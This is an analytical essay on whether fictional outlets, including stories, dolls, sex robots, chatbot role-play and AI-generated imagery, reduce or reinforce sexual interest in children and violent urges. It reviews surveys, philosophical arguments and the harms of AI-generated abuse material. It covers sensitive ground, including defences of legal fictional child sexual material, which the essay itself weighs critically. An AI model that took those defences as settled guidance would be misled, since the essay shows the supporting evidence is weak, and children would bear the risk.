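# Do fictional outlets reduce or reinforce dangerous sexual and violent urges, and should AI ever provide them?

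## What counts as an outlet, and how its effect could be measured

Some people have sexual or violent urges that would cause serious harm if acted on. An outlet is a fictional or simulated way of acting on such an urge, with no real victim at the moment of use. Clinicians and criminologists disagree about whether outlets make harmful acts more or less likely, and the question has become urgent now that chatbots and image generators can produce fiction on request.

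One example is a thirty-year-old man who has been attracted to children since adolescence and has never sexually touched a child. He writes sexual stories about invented children and shows them to nobody. The stories may relieve an urge he would otherwise struggle with, or they may strengthen an interest that would otherwise have stayed in the background. A violent example is a seventeen-year-old who keeps imagining killing the classmate who humiliates him, and who acts out the killing at night with a chatbot that plays the classmate. This may help him sleep better, but he may also be rehearsing an attack.

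Substitution is the claim that using an outlet replaces some harmful acts. Reinforcement is the claim that using it strengthens the urge or makes acting on it more likely. Catharsis is the idea that expressing an urge or emotion relieves it. Substitution does not depend on catharsis, because someone who spends an evening on a story is not seeking out a child during that time, whether or not the story relieves the urge.

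### Kinds of outlet

The simplest outlet is private fantasy, which leaves no trace. Others include written stories, drawn or generated images, dolls, avatars, games and role-play with a chatbot. These others count as fictional sexual material if they are sexual and do not record a real sexual act. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) points out that the field has no agreed definition, and that scripted adult pornography could count as fiction on some readings.

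Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of children, does not count as an outlet when it records real abuse, because it has a victim. CSAM made or altered with generative AI is harder to classify. It may depict a real child or come from a system trained on pictures of real children, so an image that looks wholly invented can still have a victim.

How a person uses an outlet matters as well as what it contains. Lievesley and colleagues distinguish fleeting, involuntary sexual thoughts from deliberate fantasising, in which someone builds and rehearses a scene. They argue that clinicians should ask how often, how long, how intensely and for what purpose a person fantasises, because they can learn little about risk from content alone.

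### From attraction to offence

Attraction is a pattern of arousal. Clinicians classify attraction to children by the child's stage of development: paedophilia is attraction to children before puberty, and hebephilia is attraction to children going through it. Fantasy is imagining something based on an attraction, and use of material adds something outside the mind. Willingness is a person's own estimate that he would offend, usually if nobody would find out. An offence is an act, and a contact offence is a sexual offence involving physical contact with a victim. "People attracted to children" therefore includes both those who have offended and those who have not.

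Whitten, Salter and Woodlock (2026), in *Exploring Patterns of Men's Self-Reported Sexual Behaviours, Feelings, and Interests Towards Children*, asked about these steps separately in an anonymous survey of 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these men, 8.0% reported sexual feelings towards people under 18, and 7.4% said they would very likely or definitely have sexual contact with a child of 14 or under if it stayed secret. In addition, 5.5% said they would watch CSAM if sure of anonymity, and 3.5% said they had watched it on purpose. Sexual contact, as adults, with someone under 18 was reported by 4.6%, which includes some lawful relationships between people close in age.

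Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children*, sorted the same men into four groups. Of these men, 83.5% reported neither sexual interest in children nor sexual behaviour involving minors, 5.5% reported interest only, 6.4% behaviour only, and 4.6% both. So a little over half of the men with an interest reported no such behaviour, and more than half of the men with the behaviour reported no interest. The second proportion is partly an artefact of the survey's age limits, which were 15 for interest and 18 for behaviour. A man whose interest and behaviour involved only 17-year-olds would be counted as "behaviour only".

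However, studies of convicted men point the same way. Lievesley and colleagues estimate that attraction to children is the main motive for roughly 25–50% of imprisoned child sexual offenders. Hoffmann, Sinke and colleagues (2025), in *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample*, cite research in which men primarily attracted to adults may account for half of such offences or slightly more. A preference for children is much more common among men with several victims. Woodlock and colleagues cite tests of genital arousal that found it in 78% of such men who had abused girls and 89% of those who had abused boys.

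In the psychologist Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model, a sexual offence requires a motive, such as attraction to children or a very high sex drive, and something that overcomes restraint, such as antisocial traits or alcohol. It also requires access to a victim. Many people attracted to children have only the motive. Some people who offend against children have little or no attraction to them and act out of opportunity, stress or a general disregard for rules.

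*Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors* (Chronos and Jahnke, 2025) pooled 34 studies that compared people attracted to children who had offended with those who had not. Those who had offended showed a stronger preference for children over adults, weaker control of sexual impulses, more beliefs that excuse abuse and more contact with children. General impulsivity, empathy, loneliness and substance abuse did not reliably separate the groups, which fits the model only in part. An outlet for attraction to children can at most replace offences that the attraction drives, and a large share of offences have other causes.

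Violence has a similar gap between thought and act. Violent ideation means recurrent thoughts or fantasies of seriously hurting others, and single thoughts of this kind are common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on the subject, cites an early survey in which 68% of American undergraduates had had at least one homicidal thought in their lives. The University of Cambridge reports that about 25% of 17-year-old boys and 13% of girls in a Zurich study had fantasised within the past month about killing someone they knew. Of the 5,726 Chinese adolescents in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, 9.9% reported murderous thoughts, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% an attempt. At most, then, about one in sixteen of those who reported murderous thoughts also reported an attempt.

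### How common sexual interest in children is among men

Estimates vary with the question. The three-country survey has produced several: 8.0% in Whitten and colleagues, 10.1% in Woodlock and colleagues (the sum of the two groups with an interest), and 13.1% in *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours Differentiating Men*. All three figures come from the same men, so the difference comes from the counting rules. Estimates from small samples vary more. In *Overlap in Erotic Age Preferences*, 17.6% of 170 volunteers, nearly all of them men, reported some sexual interest in prepubescent girls.

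*Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children* summarises a systematic review by Savoie and colleagues, which found that the average prevalence of sexual interest in children ranged from 2.1% to 24%, depending on the definition. After excluding the studies most open to bias, the reviewers estimated 2.1% for interest in prepubescent children and 2.6% for interest in pubescent children. A stronger attraction to children than to adults is much rarer. Chronos and Jahnke cite a survey in which 12 of 8,718 men, about one in a thousand, reported it for children under 12. Two or three men in a hundred is a reasonable working figure for some interest in prepubescent children, and most of those men are also attracted to adults.

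Clinical diagnosis is narrower still. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires that a person has acted on the attraction or suffers marked distress or difficulty because of it.

### Three levels of prevention

Primary prevention addresses everyone, for example through school lessons. Secondary prevention helps people at risk of offending before they do so. Tertiary prevention tries to stop people who have already offended from doing so again. *Adapting a selective parent-focused child sexual abuse prevention curriculum* explains that roughly the same levels are also called universal, selective and indicated. The terms are used loosely, and in *Examining Attitudes Conducive to Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, "secondary" also covers adults who are already offending.

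The man with the stories would be a candidate for secondary prevention. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Talking for Change, a Canadian therapy programme for people like him, which had received 162 referrals by the time of the evaluation. In the three-country survey, 43.8% of the men with a sexual interest in children said they wanted help with it. An outlet could in principle be used in secondary or tertiary prevention, but evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other, because prisoners differ from people who have never offended.

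### What each kind of study can show

In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign people at random to different conditions and measure what happens over the next minutes or hours. Lievesley and colleagues describe one in which people who moved their eyes from side to side while fantasising found the fantasy less vivid and less arousing than people who did not. Random assignment makes it likely that the eye movements caused the difference. But laboratory studies of outlets measure stand-ins for harm, such as ratings of arousal, rather than assaults, and researchers have to assume that a change in the stand-in would lead to a change in crime.

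Cross-sectional surveys question people once and compare groups. *Men Presenting With Sexual Thoughts of Children or Coercion* (Turner-Moore and Waterman, 2017) compared 93 men imprisoned for sexual offences, 93 imprisoned for other crimes and 93 men from the community with no history of sexual offending. Sexual thoughts about children were associated with sexual offending in all three analyses, while thoughts with a theme of force generally were not. This design cannot show whether the thoughts came before or after the offence.

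It also cannot remove a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what they do afterward. Chronos and Jahnke found that, among people attracted to children, those who had offended were more likely to have been in therapy. Few people would conclude that therapy causes abuse, because courts order offenders into treatment and people who fear they will offend seek it out. In surveys of doll owners or readers of fictional material, selection could likewise make the outlet look more harmful or more helpful than it is.

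A cohort study follows the same people over time, so it can at least establish the order of events. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, used a Zurich cohort that began with 1,675 first-grade pupils in 2004. Boys who consumed more adult-only media at 11 reported more violent ideation between 17 and 24. The media could have caused this, or aggressive boys may choose such media. Eisner and colleagues therefore ran a second set of models that adjusted for childhood aggressiveness, and some associations shrank sharply. For boys, the standardised link between low self-control at 11 and later violent ideation fell from 0.39 to 0.14. Such adjustments can't account for traits the study didn't measure.

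Natural experiments use an outside event that changes access for some people and not others, such as a ban in one country but not in its neighbour. Users did not choose the change, so selection bias is less of a problem. But the results usually describe whole populations, and a fall in a national crime rate could hide a rise among the few people at highest risk.

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. Researchers would assign people at risk of offending to use an outlet or not, then count offences for years. Such a trial is out of the question for CSAM, because the material is itself the product of abuse. The objection to a trial of fictional material is that, if Reinforcement is true, it would harm children who never consented to it. Researchers could instead randomise help with giving up an outlet that people already use. If Substitution is true, this trial would be more dangerous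 than the first, even though it looks safer.

### Why offences are hard to count

All of these designs need a measure of harm, and official records miss most of it. *Two Sides of One Coin*, a German comparison of convicted and unconvicted offenders, estimates that courts convict at most one-tenth of child sexual offenders. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011), in *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses*, pooled studies of men with online sexual offences and found that about 12% had a contact offence on the official record. In the studies that also used the men's own accounts, the share was 55%, according to Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*. Relying on convictions in a study of outlets could therefore make a group look safe when its offences had gone undetected.

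People asked directly may not answer truthfully, because admitting to an attraction, let alone an offence, can bring disgrace and possibly prosecution. Turner-Moore and Waterman included a scale to detect people who habitually give flattering answers. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on the confidentiality of German clinicians, who need not report past offences unknown to the authorities. Elsewhere the law may require a report, and a professional may have a "duty to warn", a legal duty to act when a client poses a serious danger to others. Indirect tests, such as timing how long a man looks at pictures of people of different ages, avoid the direct question, but volunteers told to imitate another preference have managed to fake the results.

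Online panels can also overcount. Whitten and colleagues dropped 1,506 men who failed attention checks, but the checks may have missed others like them. About half of the men who reported both interest and behaviour also said they worked with children, against 14% of men who reported neither. Woodlock and colleagues interpret this as men making choices that give them access to children. Some of the difference could equally come from respondents who tick yes to everything, and a few dozen of them would matter in a group of 227.

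The label "non-offending" needs checking too. Hoffmann and colleagues counted men who had used CSAM but never touched a child as having no offences. Chronos and Jahnke excluded two studies that classified men this way.

The last factor is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group before any intervention. Suppose two in every hundred members of a group would commit a contact offence within five years, and an outlet halved this. In a study of 200 users and 200 non-users, we would expect two users and four non-users to offend, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low base rates also distort predictions about individuals. Public Safety Canada warns that existing risk tools would overestimate the danger from online offenders, because so few of them reoffend sexually.

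### Three positions

Three positions remain because the evidence is so hard to gather. Defenders of outlets hold that they prevent harm, because people do not choose their attractions, an outlet replaces some acts that would have victims, and taking it away leaves only suppression. Opponents hold that outlets increase harm, because repetition strengthens an urge and weakens the belief that acting on it is wrong. Some opponents add that sexual fiction about children is wrong whatever its effects. The third position is that the effect depends on the person. The same story might be harmless to a man with firm self-control and dangerous to one who already has excuses for abuse and access to a child, so an average effect of zero would not show that the story is safe for either man.

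## The argument that fictional outlets prevent harm

Defenders of outlets start with the case of a man who has an attraction he did not choose and can never lawfully act on. He may live with it for decades, so they focus on what he does with it. In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, the philosophers Moen and Sterri (2018) argue that policy should address "the real problem: harm to children" and not give vent to disgust. On their view, a man who turns to a doll or a drawing instead of a child may be following one of the best strategies open to him. They quote James Cantor, a psychologist who works with child sex offenders and has observed that men offend when they feel most desperate. Cantor says that by blocking harmless ways of masturbating, "all we are doing is making them more desperate".

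Several different mechanisms could make this true, and defenders often run them together. The oldest, catharsis, is also the weakest.

### Catharsis from Aristotle to the drive models

Aristotle wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy arouses pity and fear and so brings about a catharsis, Greek for a purging or cleansing, of such emotions. He did not explain the term there, and scholars still dispute whether he meant that audiences get rid of these emotions or learn to feel them properly. In the *Politics* he compared the effect of sacred music on frenzied people to a medical cure. The classicist Jacob Bernays defended the medical reading of catharsis in 1857.

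Sigmund Freud applied the idea of catharsis to therapy. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), he and Josef Breuer reported that patients lost their symptoms when they recalled a distressing event and expressed the emotion they had held back at the time. Freud soon dropped this "cathartic method", but he still thought of drives as pressures that build up and need to be discharged. Later writers applied similar models to violence. In *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), John Dollard and colleagues proposed that frustration creates an impulse to aggression and that any aggressive act weakens the impulse to commit another. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that aggressive energy accumulates until something releases it, and he recommended sport as a safe release.

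Aristotle and the early Freud give little support to the idea that fictional outlets prevent harm. Aristotle's spectators feel pity and fear for someone else and do not rehearse an act they want to commit. Breuer and Freud's patients described past events. Only the drive models imply that acting out a wish in fiction makes a person want the real thing less. For aggression, experiments on venting have mostly contradicted that prediction.

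Sexual release works in the sense that arousal falls after orgasm, but arousal comes back, much as hunger does after a meal. Lievesley and colleagues suggest that fiction could give a feeling of release that reduces the motivation to seek out a child. But a man could feel this release every night and still be just as motivated the following week.

### Time spent on an outlet

A better argument is that time spent on an outlet is not spent offending. This argument does not depend on any theory of drives. Criminologists call the similar effect of prison "incapacitation", because a prisoner cannot burgle houses while he is locked up, however prison affects his character.

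How much harm a fictional outlet prevents depends on what it replaces. If a seventeen-year-old who uses a chatbot to act out killing a classmate would otherwise have watched television, the outlet prevents nothing. It could prevent a good deal if he would otherwise have gone looking for the classmate, or if a man attracted to children would have spent the same hours trying to contact them online. People at risk of offending are not dangerous most of the time, so an outlet has to replace some of the few hours when they are.

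The effect also ends with the session. Zara, Veggi and Farrington (2021), in *Sexbots as Synthetic Companions*, worry that sex robots might divert a person's interest only for a while and reinforce the fantasy in the meantime. An outlet could therefore prevent an offence in the short term but make one more likely later.

### Sexual frustration and the Good Lives Model

Lievesley and colleagues base their version of the frustration argument on the Good Lives Model, a theory of rehabilitation. According to this model, everyone pursues certain basic goods, such as happiness and excellence in play, and treatment should help offenders obtain them without harming others. Sexual satisfaction is one of these goods. People attracted to children need it as much as anyone, but they cannot pursue it with children without committing a crime that can cause lasting trauma. Lievesley and colleagues argue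 that fiction may be a workable alternative.

Proponents cite studies of how people cope with attraction to children. People who suppress this attraction rate their own risk of offending as higher. Some men interviewed by Houtepen and colleagues used masturbatory fantasy to cope, and so avoided CSAM. But others attracted to children say they manage their risk by not masturbating, which suggests they feel that indulging arousal strengthens it. The finding on suppression may also reflect a selection effect, since people who feel close to offending have the most reason to suppress their attraction.

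Other evidence on frustration is thin. Moen and Sterri cite a review that links offending to "pervasive loneliness", but loneliness did not reliably distinguish offenders from non-offenders in the studies that Chronos and Jahnke pooled. Lievesley and colleagues describe work by Seto and colleagues, who found that a high sex drive went with a closer match between fantasies and behaviour for most sexual interests, but a looser match for interest in children. Men with a high drive may find other outlets, such as adult partners. A second research team had too few cases to check this.

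If the explanation is right, it supports sexual satisfaction in general rather than fiction about children in particular. Most men with some sexual interest in children are also attracted to adults, so a relationship with an adult, or fiction about adults, might meet the same need with less risk. The argument from frustration is strongest for the much smaller group attracted only to children.

### Keeping people away from CSAM

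Fictional outlets might also prevent harm if people use them instead of viewing CSAM. Viewing CSAM adds to the harm done to the child in it, even if the viewer never touches a child himself. Whether fiction replaces CSAM is easier to test than whether it prevents assaults, because viewing CSAM is a frequent behaviour that people can report week by week.

Defenders can point to an internet survey by David Riegel of 290 men attracted to boys. According to Moen and Sterri, 84% said erotica about boys was a useful substitute for sexual contact. Zara and colleagues report from the same survey that 84.5% rarely or never felt more inclined to seek out boys after viewing it. But these men had reason to defend material they enjoyed. Zara and colleagues also describe the material as child pornography, so the survey cannot show that fiction keeps anyone away from CSAM.

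The effect of fiction on people who do not yet view CSAM also matters. In the survey by Whitten and colleagues, about 35 men in every thousand had deliberately watched CSAM, and at least 20 others said they would if they were sure of anonymity. If fiction led seven of the 35 viewers to stop but seven of the 20 others to start, the number of viewers would stay the same. Defenders of fictional outlets need evidence about both groups, but they usually discuss only the first.

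### The philosophical case

Moen and Sterri's argument runs as follows:

1. People do not choose to be attracted to children and cannot choose to stop, so the attraction in itself is not immoral.
2. Sexual contact with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm.
3. Fiction made without a real child does not expose any child to that harm directly.
4. Using such fiction is therefore wrong only if it is disrespectful or shows bad character, or if it makes abuse more likely.
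5. A man who uses fiction in order to leave children alone is showing them respect and concern.
6. The evidence suggests that access to such outlets reduces abuse.
7. Using fiction can therefore be morally permissible, and for some men it may be the best option available.

Sterri and Earp (2021), in *The Ethics of Sex Robots*, make a related case about sex robots in general. They argue that a robot that is a mere machine can no more be wronged than a dishwasher can. Making and using it may still harm people, because private acts can carry social meanings that the user does not intend. They conclude that governments should regulate for harm reduction, accepting that the practice will exist and limiting the damage, as some do with drugs and sex work.

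Gordon and Nyholm's *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots* shows that Kant's ethics, which does not judge acts by their results, can also support the third premise. Kant held that we have direct duties only to rational beings, and a robot is not one. But he also thought that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to people, and using robots built to look like children might have a similar effect. Gordon and Nyholm find the Kantian case inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether it does. The premise fails for any generated image that depicts a real child or comes from a system trained on abuse images.

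The fifth premise is a reply to the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that people who use such robots either desire real abuse or lack moral sensitivity. Moen and Sterri are willing to accept this about someone who uses one for fun, but they deny it about a man who cannot change his attraction and uses a substitute to spare children. They add that most such men report longing for affection and not wanting to hurt anyone. This separates wanting sexual contact from wanting to harm, although Moen and Sterri themselves say such contact carries a high risk of serious harm. They concede that some men do want to hurt children, and their reply does not cover those men.

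The argument depends mostly on its sixth premise. To support it, Moen and Sterri rely on Riegel's survey and on a six-year study by Jerome Endrass and colleagues of people charged with possessing CSAM. Endrass and colleagues concluded that viewing CSAM was not by itself a risk factor for contact offences among people who had never committed one. Moen and Sterri also cite falls in reported sex crimes after pornography became easier to obtain in several countries, including the Czech Republic, which lifted its ban in 1989.

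None of this isolates the effect of fiction. Endrass and colleagues studied users of CSAM, and a study that relies on official records misses most contact offences. In the Czech case, communist rule collapsed in the same year, which probably changed policing and the reporting of crime. Moen and Sterri write that they know of no study showing the opposite pattern, but in a note to that sentence they mention one from Norway, where the spread of broadband may have increased sexual violence, including the abuse of children. They also reject Danaher's description of the research on abuse material and abuse as "mixed" and see a "clear tendency" towards less abuse, but Danaher's description is more accurate. Without the sixth premise, their argument shows that fiction with no real child in it may have no direct victim, but not that it protects anyone.

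### Arkin's proposal and the comparison with methadone

In 2014 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known proposal for using an outlet as treatment. At a panel on robot ethics in Berkeley, he suggested that child-like robots could help paedophiles "the way methadone is used to treat drug addicts", according to Gizmodo's *Should Pedophiles Be Allowed To Use Child Sexbots?* Arkin opposed recreational use and worried that a black market would develop outside the clinic. He wanted controlled research on whether such robots could stop convicted offenders from reoffending, and did not assume what it would find. Success in preventing reoffending, known as tertiary prevention, would not show that robots help people who have never offended.

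Borenstein and Arkin's *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy* treats it as an open question whether such robots would make users more or less violent, and lists reducing reoffending among sex offenders as one possible goal for research.

Zara and colleagues report that roboticists have been the most favourable to using sex robots in treatment and specialists in sexual offending the most critical. They also surveyed 344 Italian men, 100 of them convicted of sexual offences. The convicted men were less likely than the others to believe that this would reduce the risk of sexual violence. These opinions do not show whether the treatment would work, but they suggest that many of the intended patients doubt it.

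Methadone works because it is a long-acting opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving without the highs and lows of heroin. Doctors can set a dose, watch the patient swallow it and test his urine for heroin. Randomised trials have found that it keeps people in treatment and reduces heroin use.

A fictional outlet has no established dose, since nobody knows how many hours with a story or a doll would lower an urge, or whether the amount needed would stay constant. A clinic could perhaps control access to a robot kept on its premises. But *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that people use generated material in private, in unlimited amounts and with no supervision.

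Moen and Sterri suggest that men could register with a psychiatrist in exchange for legal access, but worry that this might be too strict because many would be afraid to register. Without that supervision, though, the comparison with methadone would be less plausible.

It is also unknown whether outlets reduce harm. *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* (2025), a commentary on work by Cuvalo and Wekerle, endorses their point that no empirical evidence shows that men who use child-like dolls pose less risk to children than men who do not. A doctor can learn within days that methadone is failing, whereas a failed outlet might be discovered only years later, through a victim. The methadone patient also bears most of the risk of his treatment, while much of the risk of an outlet falls on children.

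The comparison does not rule out research. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the idea that AI-generated CSAM is harmless, but they accept that carefully controlled synthetic material might help some people live without offending if it neither depicts real children nor is built from representations of them.

Lievesley and colleagues also call for studies, not for clinics to provide dolls or stories. They want to know why people attracted to children use fiction, when it raises or lowers risk, and how it affects whether they seek help. Among other things, they suggest adding fiction to an existing course for people with offence-related sexual thoughts, such as the Healthy Sex Programme in the UK, and measuring whether harmful fantasies and sexual preoccupation decline. Researchers would test it in the community only if that succeeded. They acknowledge that nobody has tested any such material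 in treatment. The Prostasia Foundation, a nonprofit active in this debate, funded the paper, and one of the paper's authors runs the foundation.

### What the position predicts

If outlets satisfy an urge, people in laboratory studies should report a weaker urge after using one, and it should still be weaker days later. Over repeated sessions, they should not want more of the material or more extreme material. A drop straight after orgasm would prove little, since orgasm to fantasies about adults would also produce one. A fair comparison is with people who had an orgasm without the outlet. The argument from time makes no laboratory prediction because it concerns what people would otherwise have been doing.

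If fictional outlets prevent harm, population data should show offences falling when fiction becomes easier to obtain and rising when a country bans it. The change could be small even if outlets work well. Suppose attraction to children drives 40% of child sexual offences, outlet users would otherwise commit a quarter of those, and the outlet halves their offending. Total offences would then fall by only 5%, and a change in how many victims come forward could easily hide that.

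If fictional outlets prevent harm, the same man should offend less and view less CSAM in months when he uses one than in months when he does not. Losing access should raise his risk of offending. The benefit should be greatest among men attracted only to children, and close to zero among men who offend out of opportunity or disregard for rules. Evidence that users made more excuses for abuse or sought more contact with children would count against the argument, even if those users felt calmer.

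## The argument that fictional outlets increase harm or are wrong in themselves

Opponents of fictional outlets believe that how a man responds to his attraction can change it, whereas defenders mostly treat the attraction as fixed and ask how he can best live with it. Opponents suggest that fiction could condition his arousal, let him rehearse an offence, leave him wanting stronger material, supply him with excuses or lead him to people who approve. Only conditioning has support from controlled experiments, which used adult erotica or vibration as the reward. Researchers have inferred the other effects mainly from surveys and from studies of people who use CSAM. Some opponents also argue, independently of these effects, that children should not be put at risk for an adult's sexual satisfaction.

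### Conditioning

McGuire, Carlisle and Young proposed in 1965 that masturbation trains sexual preferences. As Akins (2004) summarises their account in *The Role of Pavlovian Conditioning in Sexual Behavior*, an accidental early sexual experience gives a boy something to fantasise about. He returns to the fantasy while masturbating, and because it repeatedly comes just before orgasm, which acts as a reward, it becomes more arousing and he chooses it more often. Other fantasies get less use and lose their appeal or fade away.

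If this is right, relief after orgasm is misleading. The thirty-year-old who writes stories may feel calmer that evening, but he has also strengthened the interest he will feel the next day. Men attracted to both children and adults would have the most to lose, because fiction about children could displace their fantasies about adults, which they could lawfully act on.

In 1966 Rachman showed men a slide of black boots followed by a slide of a naked woman. After many pairings the boots alone aroused them, but the study lacked proper controls. Plaud and Martini ran a better experiment in 1999 with nine men. Three saw a picture of a jar of pennies just before sexual images they had chosen, and over three sessions they became aroused by the jar. The other six saw the jar after the images or at random times, and it did not come to arouse them. Akins knew of no other adequately controlled experiment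 on men.

Later work has found much the same. *The role of conditioning, learning and dopamine in sexual behavior*, a review of animal and human studies, concludes that men and women can learn to respond sexually to a new cue, but describes the human demonstrations as "neither numerous nor robust". In *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses*, which used vibration as the reward, men learned a weaker response than women.

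These experiments show that a neutral picture can acquire some sexual meaning, but not that a fantasy a man already finds arousing will arouse him more with repeated orgasms. In an experiment by Langevin and Martin, the learned response disappeared after men had seen the cue ten times without the reward, although a man who uses an outlet would rarely have that experience. Clinicians also have a weak record of using orgasm to move arousal towards adults, which is another reason to doubt that conditioning easily changes a preference.

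### Rehearsing a script

Psychologists call a person's memory of how a situation usually goes, and what to do in it, a "script." Huesmann (1986), in *Psychological Processes Promoting the Relation Between Exposure to Media Violence*, argues that children learn aggressive scripts by watching violence. Aggressive children then watch more of it, and later cues can bring the scripts back to mind. If nothing interrupts this cycle, aggressive habits can last into adulthood.

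Opponents of outlets extend the theory from watching to imagining. A script someone has gone over many times should come to mind faster and feel more natural when he is angry, or alone with a child. On this view, the seventeen-year-old who acts out killing his classmate every night would be practising the killing.

In *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022) surveyed 412 adults, about three-quarters of them women. People who thought more often about hurting others reported more aggression in their past, even after the analysis controlled for angry brooding and approval of violence. Unwanted violent thoughts were instead associated with obsessive beliefs, and the people who had them felt that the thoughts contradicted who they were. Such thoughts are common in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where clinicians do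 not regard them as a sign of danger. Whether the seventeen-year-old welcomes his fantasies may therefore matter more than how violent they are.

The survey cannot show that rehearsal causes aggression. It asked about aggressive acts since the age of 13 and about current violent thoughts, so many of the acts came before the thoughts. A third factor, such as being bullied, could also cause both. Eisner and colleagues cite research in which being bullied predicted an increase in violent ideation, and it could also lead a teenager to fight. They also cite a theory that violent fantasies evolved partly to help people "rehearse scenarios" and "calculate consequences". Someone who thinks through the consequences of an attack may decide against it.

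The evidence on sexual fantasies has similar gaps. According to *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion*, between 50% and 80% of men convicted of sexual offences reported fantasies of sexual assault and violence. Some researchers describe such fantasies as "cognitive try-outs". But between 8% and 38% of people in community samples also reported fantasies of coercing or raping someone, and most of them presumably never do it. Turner-Moore and Waterman generally found no link between sexual thoughts of force and sexual offending.

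### Tolerance

According to the tolerance argument, repeated exposure weakens a person's response to the same material, so he looks for something newer or more extreme, and eventually for something illegal. Researchers call this the content progression thesis.

Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019), in *Testing the content progression thesis*, followed male adolescents over time to see whether pornography use led to a preference for coercive and violent material. In a summary for the Kinsey Institute, *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?*, Lehmiller (2020) reports that the results challenge the idea that users necessarily build up a tolerance. He adds that future studies should run longer and cover a wider range of extreme material. The 2019 study did not concern people attracted to children.

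de Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, looked for escalation among 228 men aged 18 to 35, most of them students. For each category of pornography they multiplied how often a man watched it, from 0 to 4, by how far his arousal fell short of the maximum of 4. A man who watched a category "all the time" but rated his arousal at 1 would score 12 out of a possible 16. Average scores were low, at around 3 for the most popular mainstream categories and 1 for drawn pornography.

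The categories fell into five clusters, and only the one that included drawn pornography correlated with every measure of encountering or seeking CSAM, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.33. Among the studies of tolerance, this is the most direct evidence linking fictional material to CSAM, but it is fragile. Only two of the men said they had searched for material depicting children, so one of the correlations depends on two people. The score also measures watching without much arousal, which could reflect curiosity, and it would be low for a man who greatly enjoyed drawn material. The men also answered only once, so the study can't show which kind of material they viewed first.

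Some offenders describe escalation. For *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, Stewart, Dixon and Tyler (2026) interviewed nine men referred for treatment in New Zealand, whose accounts included a progression through legal and illegal sexual behaviour. The interviews show that such escalation happens but not how often, because men who used legal material for years and went no further were not in treatment.

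It is also unclear how tolerance would affect someone with an unlimited supply of fiction. He might want real abuse because fiction no longer arouses him, or he might only want new fiction, which a generator can always provide. Opponents need evidence of the first outcome, and evidence that users get bored is not enough.

### Excuses and approval

A man who uses fiction can tell himself that nobody is harmed, and he may be right if his stories describe invented children and he shows them to nobody. Opponents worry that he will then come to believe that abuse does not harm real children either. *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls (2020)*, a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, suggests that dolls could encourage this belief because they give no emotional feedback, such as signs of distress. The review calls the evidence on dolls "very weak" and describes escalation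 to contact offences as possible but unproven.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which people who use CSAM tend to play down its harm rather than openly approve of abuse. They expect users of AI-generated CSAM to do the same, and to find it easier. In a British survey, 40% of adults either thought that AI-generated CSAM was legal or did not know. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending is "scant". Chronos and Jahnke found more beliefs that excuse abuse among people who had offended, but offenders may adopt these beliefs after the act.

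Other users can strengthen an excuse by agreeing with it. Christensen, Pearson and Moritz (2022), in *Virtual child sexual abuse material depicts fictitious children*, note that some offenders are lonely and have few close relationships. An online community can give them belonging and approval, which may reward them for offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also quote a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, describing forum users who discussed sharing AI-generated images with people who had not offended, as a "gateway" to real CSAM. This is direct evidence of what those users intended, but not of whether the images would lead people to real CSAM. The argument also hardly applies to someone who writes in private and never joins such a group.

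### The seven harms of AI-generated CSAM

In 2025 Ó Ciardha, a researcher at the University of Kent, published a paper with Buckley, a former head of child safety at Google, and Portnoff, of the child safety nonprofit Thorn. They list seven harms, some documented and others potential.

| Harm | How it arises | Evidence that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting real children | Users make sexual images of past victims, or of children nobody has abused before | Reports from child protection groups; in one survey, 84% of teenagers and young adults said such images harm the person shown |
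| Coercion, grooming and extortion | Offenders threaten or manipulate children with fabricated images | Fabricated images featured in 11% of financial extortion reports with identifiable tactics |
| Normalisation and desensitisation | Users come to see abuse as ordinary | Mostly studies of people who use CSAM |
| Gateway to offending | Users of legal pornography move on to CSAM, or people attracted to children lose their inhibitions | Studies of CSAM users and forum posts |
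| Exploitation by peers | Adolescents make sexual images of classmates | One in ten minors surveyed knew peers who had done so |
| Weaker detection | Investigators lose time working out whether a child is real | Reports from police bodies and child protection groups |
| Profit | Sellers offer images and custom orders | Investigations by journalists and prosecutions |

Only normalisation and the gateway effect depend on Reinforcement. The other five harms would remain even if every user felt calmer and never touched a child. Those five make a strong case against realistic generated images, but they give little reason to object to private written stories whose characters resemble no real person. The case against such stories rests mainly on normalisation and the gateway effect, the two harms with the least direct evidence.

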